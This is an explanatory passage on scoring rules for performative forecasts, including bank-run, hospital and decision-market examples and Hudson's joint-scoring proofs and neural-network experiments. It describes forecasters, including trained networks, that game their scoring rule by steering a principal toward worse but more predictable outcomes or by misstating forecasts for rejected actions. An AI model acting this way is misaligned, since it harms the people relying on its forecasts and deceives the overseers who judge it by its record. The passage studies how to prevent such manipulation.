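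The impossibility theorem for sabotage also relied on sideways moves, but it ruled out only exact alignment. This theorem also rules out approximate honesty when the allowed error is small enough. The proof establishes an unavoidable error of only about 0.013L when L is small, again measured as a distance between distributions. The true minimum may be higher, but the theorem doesn't imply disaster for a principal who can tolerate errors of a few percentage points.

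### Two honest forecasts of a bank run

Suppose the principal solved all this and could count on getting a fixed point. It might still get the wrong one. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function is

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

The bank-run example has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the newspaper publishes 0.1, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it publishes 0.9, they panic and the chance is 90%. Both forecasts are honest and perfectly accurate, but the bank probably survives in the first case and probably fails in the second.

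The quadratic rule gives both forecasts an expected score of 0.91, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank. The forecaster does have a reason to avoid 0.6, which has an expected score of 0.76. More generally, under a strictly proper rule, a fixed point that is a mixture of other fixed points never has the highest expected score, because G is strictly convex. With two outcomes, the highest-scoring fixed point is therefore always the one with the lowest or highest probability.

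The forecaster can also report values that aren't fixed points. A report of 1 produces a run with probability 0.946 and has an expected score of 0.946, the highest available. Reports near the calm end have expected scores of at most about 0.922. The quadratic rule therefore rewards the forecaster for announcing that a run is certain and so making one very likely, even though the rule treats runs and calm symmetrically. Predicting a run scores higher because readers' reactions bring the outcome closer to a prediction of disaster than to a prediction of safety.

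Adding 1 to the payment when there is no run moves the highest score from the panic end to the calm end. The calm fixed point then scores 1.81 and the panic fixed point 1.01. The best report overall is about 2%, which leaves the true chance of a run at about 8%. The depositors are much better off, though the forecast understates the risk by about six percentage points.

Honesty would be enough if the principal could restrict forecasts to events with a single, desirable fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest this as one use for a forecaster known to report fixed points. But recognising such an event requires knowing enough about how readers would react, and the principal in their model doesn't know f.

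### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Forecasts of bank runs and petrol shortages are self-reinforcing. Other forecasts undermine themselves, and then an honest forecast may not exist. Boeken and colleagues give the example of forecasting Covid-19 cases. Suppose the authorities impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, and distancing always works. Any forecast above one half leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so no forecast is correct.

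This is possible because the response function jumps from 1 to 0 at one half, so its graph never meets the diagonal. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster does best by reporting one half, which scores 0.75. In this version of the example, that report is just too low to trigger distancing, so a forecast of even odds makes an epidemic certain.

One remedy is a conditional forecast. For example, the forecaster can say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. Both statements remain true even if the authorities respond by imposing distancing. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action taken. Boeken and colleagues call such a target forecast-invariant.

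So a correct conditional forecast exists whenever the target is forecast-invariant. But a strictly proper rule, applied to the forecast for whichever action is taken, doesn't always elicit it. Boeken and colleagues prove this by constructing cases in which a true forecast prevents the action it describes.

Suppose a council is deciding whether to open an emergency clinic. The chance of a serious outbreak is 10% with the clinic and 50% without it. The council looks only at the forecast for an outbreak with the clinic open. If that forecast is below 20%, the council concludes there is little to worry about and leaves the clinic closed.

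An honest forecaster reports a 10% chance of an outbreak with the clinic open and a 50% chance with it closed. The council relaxes and leaves the clinic closed, so the forecaster's expected quadratic score is 0.75. If the forecaster instead reports 20% with the clinic open, the council opens it, and the true chance of an outbreak is 10%. The expected score is then 0.91 minus a penalty of 0.01 for the error, or 0.90. No other report has a higher expected score, so the forecaster does best by misstating the chance of an outbreak under the action the council takes.

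The lie happens to help the town here. If the event were a successful harvest, the same incentives would lead the forecaster to steer people toward a 10% chance of success when they could have had a 50% chance.

The general theorem has these conditions:

- The target is forecast-invariant, so a correct forecast always exists.
- The way the forecast determines the action is otherwise unrestricted. Either each forecast leads to one definite action, or every action keeps some chance of happening whatever the forecast.
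- The payment depends only on the forecast for the action taken and on the outcome.
- Under the scoring rule, some wrong forecast of one distribution scores less than an honest forecast of that distribution, but more than an honest forecast of some other distribution.

Under these conditions, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong even about the action that people take. The last condition requires only that a slightly wrong forecast of something easy to predict can score higher than a correct forecast of something hard to predict. The quadratic and logarithmic rules satisfy this condition, but a fixed fee doesn't, because it gives every forecast the same score.

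Randomizing the council's decision isn't enough to make the honest forecast score higher than the false one. If the council follows its usual practice nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise, the honest forecast has an expected score of about 0.77 and the false one about 0.89.

The theorem is broad because of its second condition, under which each such rule fails for some pattern of reactions, though not necessarily for every pattern. For example, a council that always read both forecasts and chose the action with the lower risk would open the clinic when told the truth. A principal that can commit to a particular way of choosing can design the payment around it, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

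### A salary and an audit

Every payment that depends on the forecast and the outcome can give the forecaster a reason to move the outcome, so a principal might check the forecast by other means. Alan Chan studies such checks in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. For example, a financial institution that misreports an economic figure may face a subpoena for its documents. In his model, an audit may expose a misreport, and the forecaster then incurs a penalty c. The chance of exposure rises with the distance between the forecast and p, the probability the event would have had without the forecast's influence.

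Chan considers two kinds of reaction. Under "drift", the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast, as the probability of high inflation might when people expect it. The petrol example is drift with p = 0.30. Under "reversion", a confident forecast pulls the true probability towards one half. If a newspaper says a candidate is almost certain to win an election, the candidate's supporters may stay at home.

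Adding an audit to a strictly proper rule reduces misreporting but never ends it. For either kind of reaction, and for any p strictly between 0 and 1 other than one half, the forecaster does better with some report near p than with p itself, however large c is. As before, this is because a tiny lie barely changes the expected audit penalty, while the gain from moving the outcome is proportional to the size of the lie.

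In the petrol example, suppose the forecaster's expected penalty from an audit is c times the squared distance between the report and 0.30. With no audit, the forecaster's best report under the quadratic rule is 0.233. The best report rises to 0.275 if c equals a full score, and to 0.296 if c is ten times a full score. That may be close enough for a principal who needs only a rough figure.

Chan also compared the quadratic and logarithmic rules numerically with the spherical rule, another standard strictly proper rule. Under drift, experts overstated probabilities above one half and understated those below it. Under reversion, they did the opposite. None of the three rules produced the most honest reports for every p under drift, so a principal without a good model of its audience has no obvious choice among them.

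In his solution, the principal stops scoring the outcome, pays the expert a fixed positive amount, and relies entirely on the audit. The expert can affect only the expected penalty, which is smallest when the report equals p, so any rule in this class elicits p whatever the audience does. Because the payment is fixed, it also never rewards harm.

Relying entirely on the audit is a problem because the audit depends on p. Chan acknowledges that making the chance of exposure depend on p assumes some knowledge of p, and that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one. An auditor who could reliably measure a forecast's distance from p would have little need for the forecast, except perhaps to get the information sooner.

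Under reversion, p may also be the wrong thing to ask for. Suppose a candidate would win with probability 0.8 if nobody published a forecast. In Chan's formula, publishing 0.8 lowers the true chance to about 0.69. A forecast of about 0.73, the fixed point, would turn out to be accurate, but the salary and audit would penalize the expert for reporting it. Chan notes that it is unsettled what manipulation means when an expert changes the probability whatever forecast they give.

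He also doubts that the scheme would work for algorithms. A human expert takes part for the salary and fears the penalty, but he finds it unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. His model also assumes that the expert already knows p. An expert who has to work to learn p would earn the same salary without doing so, and therefore has a reason to do the work only if an audit is likely to catch an uninformed guess.

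## When the forecast steers a decision

When people pay for a forecast to help them make a decision, a conditional forecast can remove the forecast's own effect on the outcome. For example, a hospital can ask for a patient's chance of dying with extra care and the chance without it. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which forecasts global temperatures for each of several scenarios of future air pollution.

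As with the Covid-19 forecasts, this works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the decision. If nurses who hear a gloomy forecast check on the patient less often, the chance of death with extra care still depends on the forecast. It can also fail if a hidden factor, such as a doctor's private impression of the patient, influences both the decision and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that a principal who knows which things influence which, but not how, can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists only if both problems are ruled out.

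### Forecasts that nobody can check

The patient either gets extra care or doesn't, so the hospital can compare only one of the two forecasts with what happened. The payment can't depend on the outcome of an action the hospital never took, so a forecaster can say anything about that action without losing accuracy points. That forecast may be the reason the hospital didn't take the action.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 how a forecaster can exploit this. Suppose one plan has a 0.5 chance of success and another has a 0.25 chance. The principal announces that it will take whichever plan has the higher forecast, a policy called the max decision rule. In Boeken and colleagues' version of the example, the principal pays the forecaster by the Brier score, which is the quadratic score without the added 1.

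If the forecaster is honest, the principal takes the better plan, and the expected score is −0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the better plan and an honest 0.25 for the other, the principal takes the worse plan, and the expected score is about −0.19. The forecaster gains about 0.06 by halving the principal's chance of success. Anyone who later checked its record would find it accurate, because its forecast for the chosen plan was honest.

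The forecaster could also have got the worse plan chosen by inflating its forecast to slightly more than 0.5. But the principal would then have tested that forecast, and the penalty for the error would have cancelled the whole gain. Understating the better plan carries no penalty, because the principal then doesn't choose that plan and never tests the forecast for it.

### Why symmetric rules fail

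To prevent this, a replacement for the Brier score should reasonably meet two conditions: an honest report must earn the highest expected score, and every report that earns that score must be honest about the action taken. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats the outcomes alike, meets both conditions when the principal uses the max decision rule.

With two outcomes and a symmetric, strictly proper rule, the honest-score function G is lowest at one half, so the forecaster expects a higher score from a plan with a 0.25 chance of success than from one with a 0.5 chance. It can always get the less promising plan chosen by understating the other plan's chance of success. The forecaster has no reason to do this only if G never falls as success becomes more likely, which is also the condition for a two-outcome rule never to reward sabotage.

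The same repair works here. The rule that gives 2r − r² for success and −r² for failure has G(q) = q². In Othman and Sandholm's example, an honest forecaster expects 0.25, and one who understates the better plan's chance of success expects 0.0625. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, credit Othman and Sandholm with this rule and extend the idea to other ways of choosing an action. Their construction works when the principal takes the action whose forecast has the highest value under some strictly convex function, because the principal can then use that function as G.

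A principal might take the action whose chance of success is farthest from one half. The function to use is then (r − 0.5)², which differs from the G of the symmetric quadratic rule only by a constant, so that rule already gives the right incentives. A symmetric rule suits a principal who wants the most predictable action, and problems arise when it is used for a principal who wants something else.

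### An intensive-care unit

Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra intensive care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. The hospital first asks for a single forecast. Any forecast over 70% gets the patient extra care, which lowers the true chance to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%, so no forecast is correct. A model trained by repeated small corrections would keep moving its forecast back and forth across the threshold.

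A forecaster that found the report with the best expected score would say exactly 70%, the highest forecast that does not trigger extra care. Its expected quadratic score would be 0.87, and 90% of the patients would die. Any report above 70% has an expected score below 0.6, because the extra care makes such a high forecast badly wrong.

The hospital then asks for both conditional forecasts and promises to choose the option with the lower forecast mortality.

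| Forecast without extra care | Forecast with extra care | Hospital's choice | True chance of death | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | Extra care | 20% | 0.84 |
| 90% | 95% | No extra care | 90% | 0.91 |

The false forecast scores higher because 90% is closer to 100% than 20% is to 0%. If extra care reduced mortality to 5%, the honest forecast would score about 0.95 and the forecaster would have no reason to lie. So whether patients die depends on which option's outcome is easier to predict, and the hospital doesn't care about that.

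Hudson's claim that only competition between forecasters can make honesty optimal here is too strong, unless the hospital insists on a symmetric rule. The hospital faces two outcomes and knows that it prefers survival, so it could apply the q² rule to the chance of survival. An honest forecaster would then expect a score of 0.64, compared with 0.01 for steering the hospital away from extra care.

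Hudson wants a symmetric rule because it spares the principal from having to state what it values. With two outcomes, the principal only has to say which is better, but with many it has to put a number on each, and a mistake in those numbers gives the forecaster a reason to steer the principal wrongly.

### Testing every action some of the time

A principal can keep a symmetric rule if it is willing to choose partly at random. Chen and Kash prove that a strictly proper rule exists whenever the principal gives every action some chance of being taken, whatever the forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give a simple formula. Take any strictly proper rule S, apply it to the forecast for the action taken, and pay

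S(forecast for that action, outcome) / probability of taking that action

If the principal has a 5% chance of taking an action, the forecaster's score for that action is multiplied by twenty whenever it is taken. The two factors cancel, so the forecaster's expected payment is the sum of the expected scores it would get if the principal could test every action. The forecast for one action therefore can't change how much the others count toward that payment.

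In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose the principal takes the plan with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time. An honest forecast has an expected total Brier score of −0.25 − 0.1875 = −0.4375. Reporting 0.2 for the better plan still gets the worse plan chosen 95% of the time, but it lowers the expected total by 0.09, to −0.5275. This is the ordinary penalty for reporting 0.2 when the true probability is 0.5.

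Randomising without the weights isn't enough, as the emergency clinic example showed. Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will study those and neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing the score on the marked question by its chance.

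A principal that dislikes taking bad actions will want to give them only a tiny chance of being taken, but this makes the stakes extreme. The table shows the trade-off in the same example. The last column gives the most that a full quadratic score can be worth, before weighting, if the principal can pay at most $100.

| Chance of taking the less promising plan | Weight on its score | Overall chance of success | Value of a full score |
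|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.375 | $50 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.4875 | $5 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.4975 | $1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.49975 | $0.10 |

With a 1% chance, the principal loses almost nothing by randomising, but a forecaster paid at most $1 for a full score has little reason to do any research. Lifting the $100 limit would restore that reason, but it would also turn most of the payment into a lottery.

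Chen and Kash also give a rule whose payments stay moderate. The principal takes each plan with a probability proportional to that plan's forecast chance of success. With forecasts of 0.5 and 0.25, it takes the better plan two times in three. It pays the forecaster 2T − Q after a success and −Q after a failure, where T is the sum of the forecast chances and Q is the sum of their squares. An honest forecaster expects to earn about 0.31, and one who understates the better plan's chance as 0.2 expects to earn about 0.22. But the principal takes the worse plan a third of the time, which lowers its chance of success from 0.5 to about 0.42.

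No scoring rule is strictly proper for a single forecaster when the principal always takes the most promising action. Changing the forecast for a rejected action often changes neither the choice nor the payment, so the same report can be best for two different beliefs. Chen and Kash prove that strict properness fails for any decision rule that sometimes excludes an action and would have made the same choice under a different forecast for that action.

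Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action. The hospital would have to withhold extra care from some patients who need it. If it did so 5% of the time, mortality among these patients would rise from 20% to 23.5%. A doctor who had just read the forecasts would be under strong pressure to ignore the lottery, and a forecaster who expects the doctor to ignore it has no reason to be honest about the rejected option. Hudson adds that if bad actions were taken with very small probability, training a model would require a very large amount of data, because forecasts about those actions can be tested only when the actions are taken.

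The principal must also know the probabilities it used. Chen and colleagues point out that it can choose them after reading the forecasts, provided it gives every action some chance, weights the score to match, and has the forecasters' trust that it will do so. But a human committee may not know whether it had a 2% or a 10% chance of picking the plan it picked. Boeken and colleagues note that the principal could use an estimate if the resulting weights were right on average, but that it is unclear whether any such estimate exists.

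### Decision markets

Randomising is even more useful when several people forecast in turn. A decision market applies a market scoring rule to conditional forecasts. Hanson, who proposed these markets in 1999, suggested cancelling all bets on actions the principal doesn't take.

Chen and colleagues show how this goes wrong for a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of a profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, so the correction is never scored and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 under the paper's version of the quadratic rule. If the trader is right about both options, the company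 then has a 1/3 chance of a profit instead of 2/5.

A rule that favours good outcomes doesn't help here, because the trader gains by correcting the old solar forecast and could still do so if G rose with the chance of a profit. According to Chen and Kash, Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule makes traders honest in a decision market that always takes the most promising action. Inverse weights do make honest forecasts the best choice for a trader who considers one forecast at a time, because the expected payment for a forecast then no longer depends on the final choice of action.

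### Paying by what the principal gets

A principal who is unwilling to randomise can give the forecaster a stake in the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, and a principal who always follows the recommendation. They call the formula for paying the expert a decision scoring rule, and call the rule proper if the expert can do no better than to recommend an action that is best for the principal and forecast its outcome honestly.

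An expert rewarded for accuracy can score higher by recommending a bad action whose outcome is easy to predict. Suppose the best action makes ten outcomes equally likely, and another action is certain to lead to the worst of them. Under the quadratic rule for many outcomes, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the terrible one, so the expert will recommend the terrible one.

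Apart from edge cases, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the payment must be a straight-line function of the principal's utility, as it must be to avoid rewarding sabotage. Their characterisation describes all such rules. Let m be the true expected utility of the recommended action and r the expert's report of it. When the principal has no private information, a decision scoring rule is proper if and only if the expected score has the form

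F(r) + f(r) · (m − r)

where F is convex and f(r) is a slope of F at r that is never negative. If f is always positive, the expert strictly prefers to recommend a best action. If F is also strictly convex, the expert strictly prefers to report m exactly.

They interpret this as the expert buying shares in the principal's project. Each share pays $1 for every unit of utility the principal gets. By reporting r, the expert buys f(r) shares at a price that depends on the number bought but not on the action recommended. Holding shares makes the expert want the project to go well, and the number bought reveals how well the expert thinks it will go.

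Suppose F(r) = r²/2, so that f(r) = r, and a patient's survival counts as one unit of utility. In Hudson's hospital, an expert who recommends extra care and reports a 0.8 chance of survival buys 0.8 of a share for $0.32. That fraction is worth $0.64 on average, so the expert expects to gain $0.32. An expert who recommends no extra care and honestly reports 0.1 expects to gain $0.005. The first expert stops buying at 0.8 because any more would cost more than its expected value.

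The principal learns which action is best and how good it is on average, but not its full distribution of outcomes. Chen and Kash had suggested that such a rule could elicit the whole forecast for the chosen action, but with three or more outcomes it can't distinguish between forecasts with the same mean utility.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's full theorem covers a principal who will see private evidence, such as a test result, before acting. The expert recommends an action for each possible result and also forecasts the result. No recommendation can change what the test shows, so McCarthy's assumption still holds for that forecast, and the principal can strictly reward the expert for making it complete and honest.

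Hudson raises three objections to paying by utility. The principal has to write down its utility function, which is often hard. The outcome may change what the principal values or its ability to report those values, so that the payment rewards the wrong thing. And the probabilities that the rule can't elicit may be useful in themselves, for example to a hospital planning how many beds it needs.

Chen and colleagues show that a principal can get an expert to recommend its favourite action if a convex function of the outcome probabilities can represent its preferences. Expected utility is one such function, but others also work. However, a hospital with one bed and two patients may think it fairer to toss a coin than to give the bed to either patient outright. A convex function can't rank the coin toss above both certain outcomes, so no payment could make an expert reliably recommend it.

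### A known gap between the actions

The payment that Boeken and colleagues base on a known utility gap recovers the full forecast for the chosen action. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the principal knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than Δ. It takes the action that looks best according to the forecast, and it pays

utility obtained + Δ · S(forecast for the action taken, outcome)

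where S is a strictly proper rule whose payments also lie between 0 and 1. Steering the principal to another action can raise the second term by at most Δ and lowers the first by more than Δ.

In the example with chances of 0.5 and 0.25, let success be worth 1 and set Δ at 0.2, below the true gap of 0.25. An honest forecaster expects 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, and one who gets the worse plan chosen expects about 0.41. If the principal multiplied the quadratic score by 10 instead of 0.2, an honest forecaster would expect 8, and one who steered the principal to the worse plan would expect about 8.4.

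Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only rules that work for every belief, including beliefs under which two actions are nearly tied. Boeken and colleagues suggest that a gap is plausible when the principal is deciding whether to take a single bold step, such as a risky operation or an unusual marketing campaign. When a principal is comparing dozens of similar options, some will almost certainly be nearly tied, so a safe Δ would be too small to pay for careful forecasting.

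A wrong guess about the gap does limited damage. If two actions differ by less than Δ in expected utility, the forecaster may steer the principal to the worse one, but the principal then loses less than Δ. A principal that knows nothing about the gap can therefore set Δ to a loss it would accept. It still has to specify its utility and has no reason to trust the forecasts for the actions it rejects.

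### An expert who cares which decision the principal makes

So far the forecaster has cared about the decision only because it affects the score. Many experts also want a particular decision for reasons of their own. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Craig Boutilier gives the example of a division head who forecasts demand for a new product. The company will fund the product's development if the forecast is high enough, and the division head will gain influence if the product is funded.

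Suppose a full quadratic score is worth $1,000 and the division head values the go-ahead at $300. The company funds development when the forecast chance of high demand is at least 0.5, but the division head believes the chance is 0.4. An honest report earns an expected $760. Reporting 0.5 earns $750 from the score plus the $300, so the division head exaggerates.

Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule that pays a proper score minus the expert's own benefit from the company's decision. Here the company deducts $300 whenever it funds development. Counting the private benefit, the expert now gets $750 by exaggerating and $760 by being honest. Boutilier proves that every proper compensation rule has this form, and that such a rule is strictly proper exactly when the underlying score is.

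The company doesn't have to reveal its threshold. It can announce the score and promise to deduct from it whatever the company's decision is worth to the expert. Without this deduction, keeping the threshold secret would weaken the temptation to exaggerate but wouldn't remove it, because an expert who can roughly guess the threshold could still gain by exaggerating.

The deduction can be so large that the expert refuses to take part. If the go-ahead were worth $2,000 to the division head, an honest forecast that led to it would leave them owing the company more than $1,000. The company could pay $2,000 when it abandons the product instead of charging $2,000 when it funds it, but then it would be paying heavily for unfavorable forecasts. Boutilier concludes that a principal should look for experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests already match its own. If the expert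 always wants the decision the principal would make, no compensation is necessary.

If the company knows only that each of the expert's possible benefits lies within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. That limit falls to δ if the company places its estimate at the same point in every range, such as the midpoint. Suppose the company uses midpoints and δ is $10. Under the quadratic rule, a misreport costs the expert $1,000 times the square of the error, so the expert never has reason to be off by more than 0.1. It gains only if the misreport changes the decision, so its true belief must be close to the threshold. The company is nearly indifferent between the two decisions there, so it loses little.

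The conflict over predictability doesn't arise in Boutilier's model, because the decision doesn't change the chance of high demand. The model also assumes that the company observes demand whatever it decides. A company that abandons a product often never finds out how many people would have bought it, and then it has no outcome to score the forecast against.

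## Scoring against other forecasters or an estimate of the truth

The rewards for sabotage, for distorting forecasts and for steering decisions all come from G, the expected score of an honest report. The other part of a forecaster's expected score, the divergence, rewards only accuracy. The remedies so far mostly reshape G so that it rises with whatever the principal wants. Two newer proposals remove G from the payment and leave only the divergence.

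A strictly proper payment based on one report and one outcome can't give an honest forecaster the same expected payment for every q, because every strictly proper rule has a strictly convex G. The principal has to subtract something that varies with q in the same way as G. Hudson subtracts the score of a rival forecaster who also knows q. Boeken and colleagues use repeated outcomes to estimate the divergence between the report and q.

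### Subtracting a rival's score

Joint scoring pays each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others. With n forecasters, each one receives

own score − (sum of the others' scores) / (n − 1)

All the scores come from the same symmetric, strictly proper rule. When the forecasts guide a decision, the scores use only the forecasts for the action the principal takes.

Suppose there are two forecasters, who report r₁ and r₂ for that action, and the true distribution is q. The first forecaster's expected payment is

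[G(q) − divergence between r₁ and q] − [G(q) − divergence between r₂ and q]

The two G terms cancel, which leaves the rival's divergence minus the forecaster's own. The forecaster can't change the rival's report, so it still does best by being honest about the chosen action.

In Hudson's hospital example, extra care cuts a patient's chance of dying from 90% to 20%, but a single forecaster scores higher by getting the hospital to withhold that care. Under joint scoring, two forecasters who are accurate about the chosen option each expect a score of zero, whichever option it is, so neither gains from making the patient's fate more predictable.

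A reader of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* asked whether competing forecasters might instead try to make the world less predictable. The reply was that this would hurt all their scores equally, so the effect would cancel out too.

### Why the best action wins

A forecaster with no reason to steer the principal might still do so. Hudson's main theorem rules this out in equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true distribution for every action. It also assumes that the principal believes the most favourable forecast it receives for each action, then takes the action that looks best. Hudson's 2024 preprint calls this decision rule "optimistic".

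With two or more forecasters, honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, and every forecast for that action is honest. Othman and Sandholm proved that a symmetric rule for one forecaster can't achieve this.

The proof starts by showing that every forecaster expects a payment of exactly zero in equilibrium. An honest forecaster never scores below the average of its rivals, so each one can secure at least zero by reporting honestly, and since the payments sum to zero, none can expect more. So if any forecaster could expect a positive payment by changing its report, the reports are not an equilibrium. The rest of the proof shows that such an opportunity exists whenever a lie leads the principal to the wrong action.

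Suppose both forecasters claim that only 10% of patients die without extra care, which makes the worse option look good, and the hospital withholds the care. If either forecaster switches to the honest 90%, the hospital will still believe the rival's 10% and make the same choice. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster who switches gains 0.8², or 0.64.

Now suppose both forecasters claim that 95% die with extra care, which makes the better option look bad. The hospital again withholds extra care. If either forecaster instead reports the honest 20%, the hospital will believe it because it is the more favourable forecast, and will give extra care. The honest forecaster then gains 0.75², or about 0.56, at its rival's expense.

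The theorem limits how wrong forecasts can be for the actions the principal rejects, though it doesn't guarantee that they are honest. Suppose a third treatment has a true mortality of 30% and one forecaster says 60%. Its rival can get the hospital to choose that treatment by claiming slightly under 20%. The rival then loses about 0.01 and the first forecaster loses 0.09, so the rival comes out ahead by about 0.08. A rival can gain this way against any forecast above 40%. The limit is much looser for treatments far worse than the best one, since a rival would have to tell a larger lie to get them chosen.

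### What the principal must commit to

A hospital that gets a forecast of 20% from one forecaster and 95% from another may not want to ignore the more pessimistic one. Hudson shows that it can average the two, as long as there are exactly two forecasters and the principal maximises expected utility or has preferences that treat mixtures of outcomes in a similarly consistent way. With three or more forecasters, one honest report may not move the average enough for the principal to choose the best action. The principal can also pick a forecaster at random and take the action that looks best according to that forecaster alone.

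Another decision rule makes honesty strictly optimal for every action, including those the principal never takes. If the forecasters disagree about any action, the principal takes one they disagree about. Otherwise, it takes the most promising action. The rule depends heavily on the forecasters being perfectly informed. If their reports contain even slight errors, they will disagree about nearly everything, and the choice will have no connection to what the principal wants.

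A more practical way to get honest forecasts for several actions is to randomise among those the principal would accept if it knew the truth. With a single forecaster, every action, even a terrible one, needs some chance of being taken. Hudson proves that with rival forecasters the principal can give the terrible actions no chance, under mild conditions on how it randomises. The hospital could choose at random between two reasonable treatments without withholding care from a patient who plainly needs it.

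The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for forecasts about several restaurants but hasn't decided what to order. A forecaster could still influence the choice of dish, perhaps by predicting that the diner won't enjoy the meal, so that the diner picks something cheap. Listing every dish at every restaurant prevents this but makes the list very long.

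Hudson shows that the principal can search such a list by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking for forecasts conditional on choosing from each half. With 1,024 dishes, this takes ten comparisons. One comparison is enough if a forecaster first predicts which dish the principal will end up choosing, and the principal then compares that dish with all the others together. That forecaster is paid separately from the competition.

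### How much depends on equal knowledge

Hudson also proves that joint scoring is essentially the only symmetric method that achieves the main theorem's guarantee for every consistent ranking of outcome distributions. Any such method must pay each forecaster its own score minus the average of the others' scores. The principal may add an amount that depends only on the other forecasters' reports, since a forecaster can't affect that part of its own payment. Hudson infers that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. The result doesn't exclude asymmetric rules, such as the q² rule for a single forecaster.

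The assumption of equal knowledge is much harder to satisfy than symmetry. When one forecaster knows more than its rival, its payment is largest in the cases where the rival is most wrong, so it has a reason to steer the principal toward those cases.

Suppose Ann knows that plan X has a 0.5 chance of success and plan Y a 0.6 chance. Bob believes the chances are 0.1 for X and 0.5 for Y, and reports those numbers. If Ann is honest, the principal chooses Y, and she expects to gain only 0.01 because Bob is nearly right about Y. If she instead reports 0.51 for X and 0.4 for Y, the highest forecast for Y is Bob's 0.5, so the principal chooses X. Ann then expects to gain almost 0.16, while the principal's chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Her record will still look excellent, because her forecast for the chosen plan is off by only one percentage point.

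This example follows from the payment formula but is not covered by Hudson's theorem, whose assumptions exclude it. Hudson lists forecasters with different information as a question for further theoretical work. Random mistakes by both forecasters may do little damage, but a lasting advantage for one of them brings back the incentive to steer the outcome.

### Experiments with eight actions

Hudson tested joint scoring on small neural networks in an artificial decision problem with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised network set the true probabilities of the outcomes. The simulated principal had randomly generated preferences and was more likely to choose actions whose forecasts gave higher expected utility.

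The predicting network learned under the logarithmic rule. Training normally adjusts a network's forecasts to fit observed outcomes. Here the adjustments also accounted for how each forecast would change the principal's choice, so training pushed the network directly towards manipulation if manipulation raised its score.

The first experiment compared ordinary scoring with two versions of joint scoring:

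- In the "exact" version, the network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts.
- In the other version, Hudson used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. Each then competed against the other.

Under ordinary scoring, the network became more accurate about whichever action the principal took than it did under either version of joint scoring. But its average accuracy over all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility stopped rising at about the same point. Under both versions of joint scoring, overall accuracy and utility kept improving, and both were higher than under ordinary scoring by statistically significant margins.

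Manipulation reinforced itself during the ordinary training. When the network's forecast for an action was badly wrong, the network could raise its score by making the principal avoid that action, and training then did less to correct the forecast.

In the second experiment, Hudson started with a network that had already learned to manipulate and tried to train it to stop. The comparison this time was a network whose training no longer took account of its effect on the principal's choice, much as if it were learning from historical data. The exact version of joint scoring performed about the same as this comparison. That makes sense because a network and its identical copy score equally whichever action the principal chooses, so the network gains nothing by changing that choice and is trained only to be accurate.

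The dropout version removed the manipulation faster and ended with better forecasts and higher utility than the comparison, but its advantage over the exact version was not statistically significant. Hudson speculates that small disagreements between forecasters help by bringing neglected actions back into use, since the more accurate forecaster gains if the principal chooses the action they disagree about.

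The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the quadratic rule, scored more than two forecasters together, trained the network on historical data first, or let the principal choose only among actions of above-median expected utility. These results are encouraging evidence that the incentive works in training as the theory predicts. But the competing forecasts came from a single model, so no forecaster could have the kind of lasting advantage Ann had over Bob. The networks also could affect outcomes only through their forecasts.

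### Giving two forecasters separate tasks

In an online exchange with Hudson, Caspar Oesterheld suggested that a principal with two well-informed forecasters could divide the work between them instead of making them compete. One forecaster recommends an action and receives a share of the principal's utility from it. The other forecasts that action's outcome and receives an ordinary strictly proper score. The recommender's share gives it a reason to recommend the best action. The other forecaster can't influence the choice, so it has no reason to lie. Unlike joint scoring, this also works when the two forecasters have different information.

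Hudson replied that joint scoring can reward forecasters without the principal having to specify a utility function. Hudson argued that if people could describe their values accurately enough, they could train an AI system to pursue them directly and wouldn't need its forecasts.

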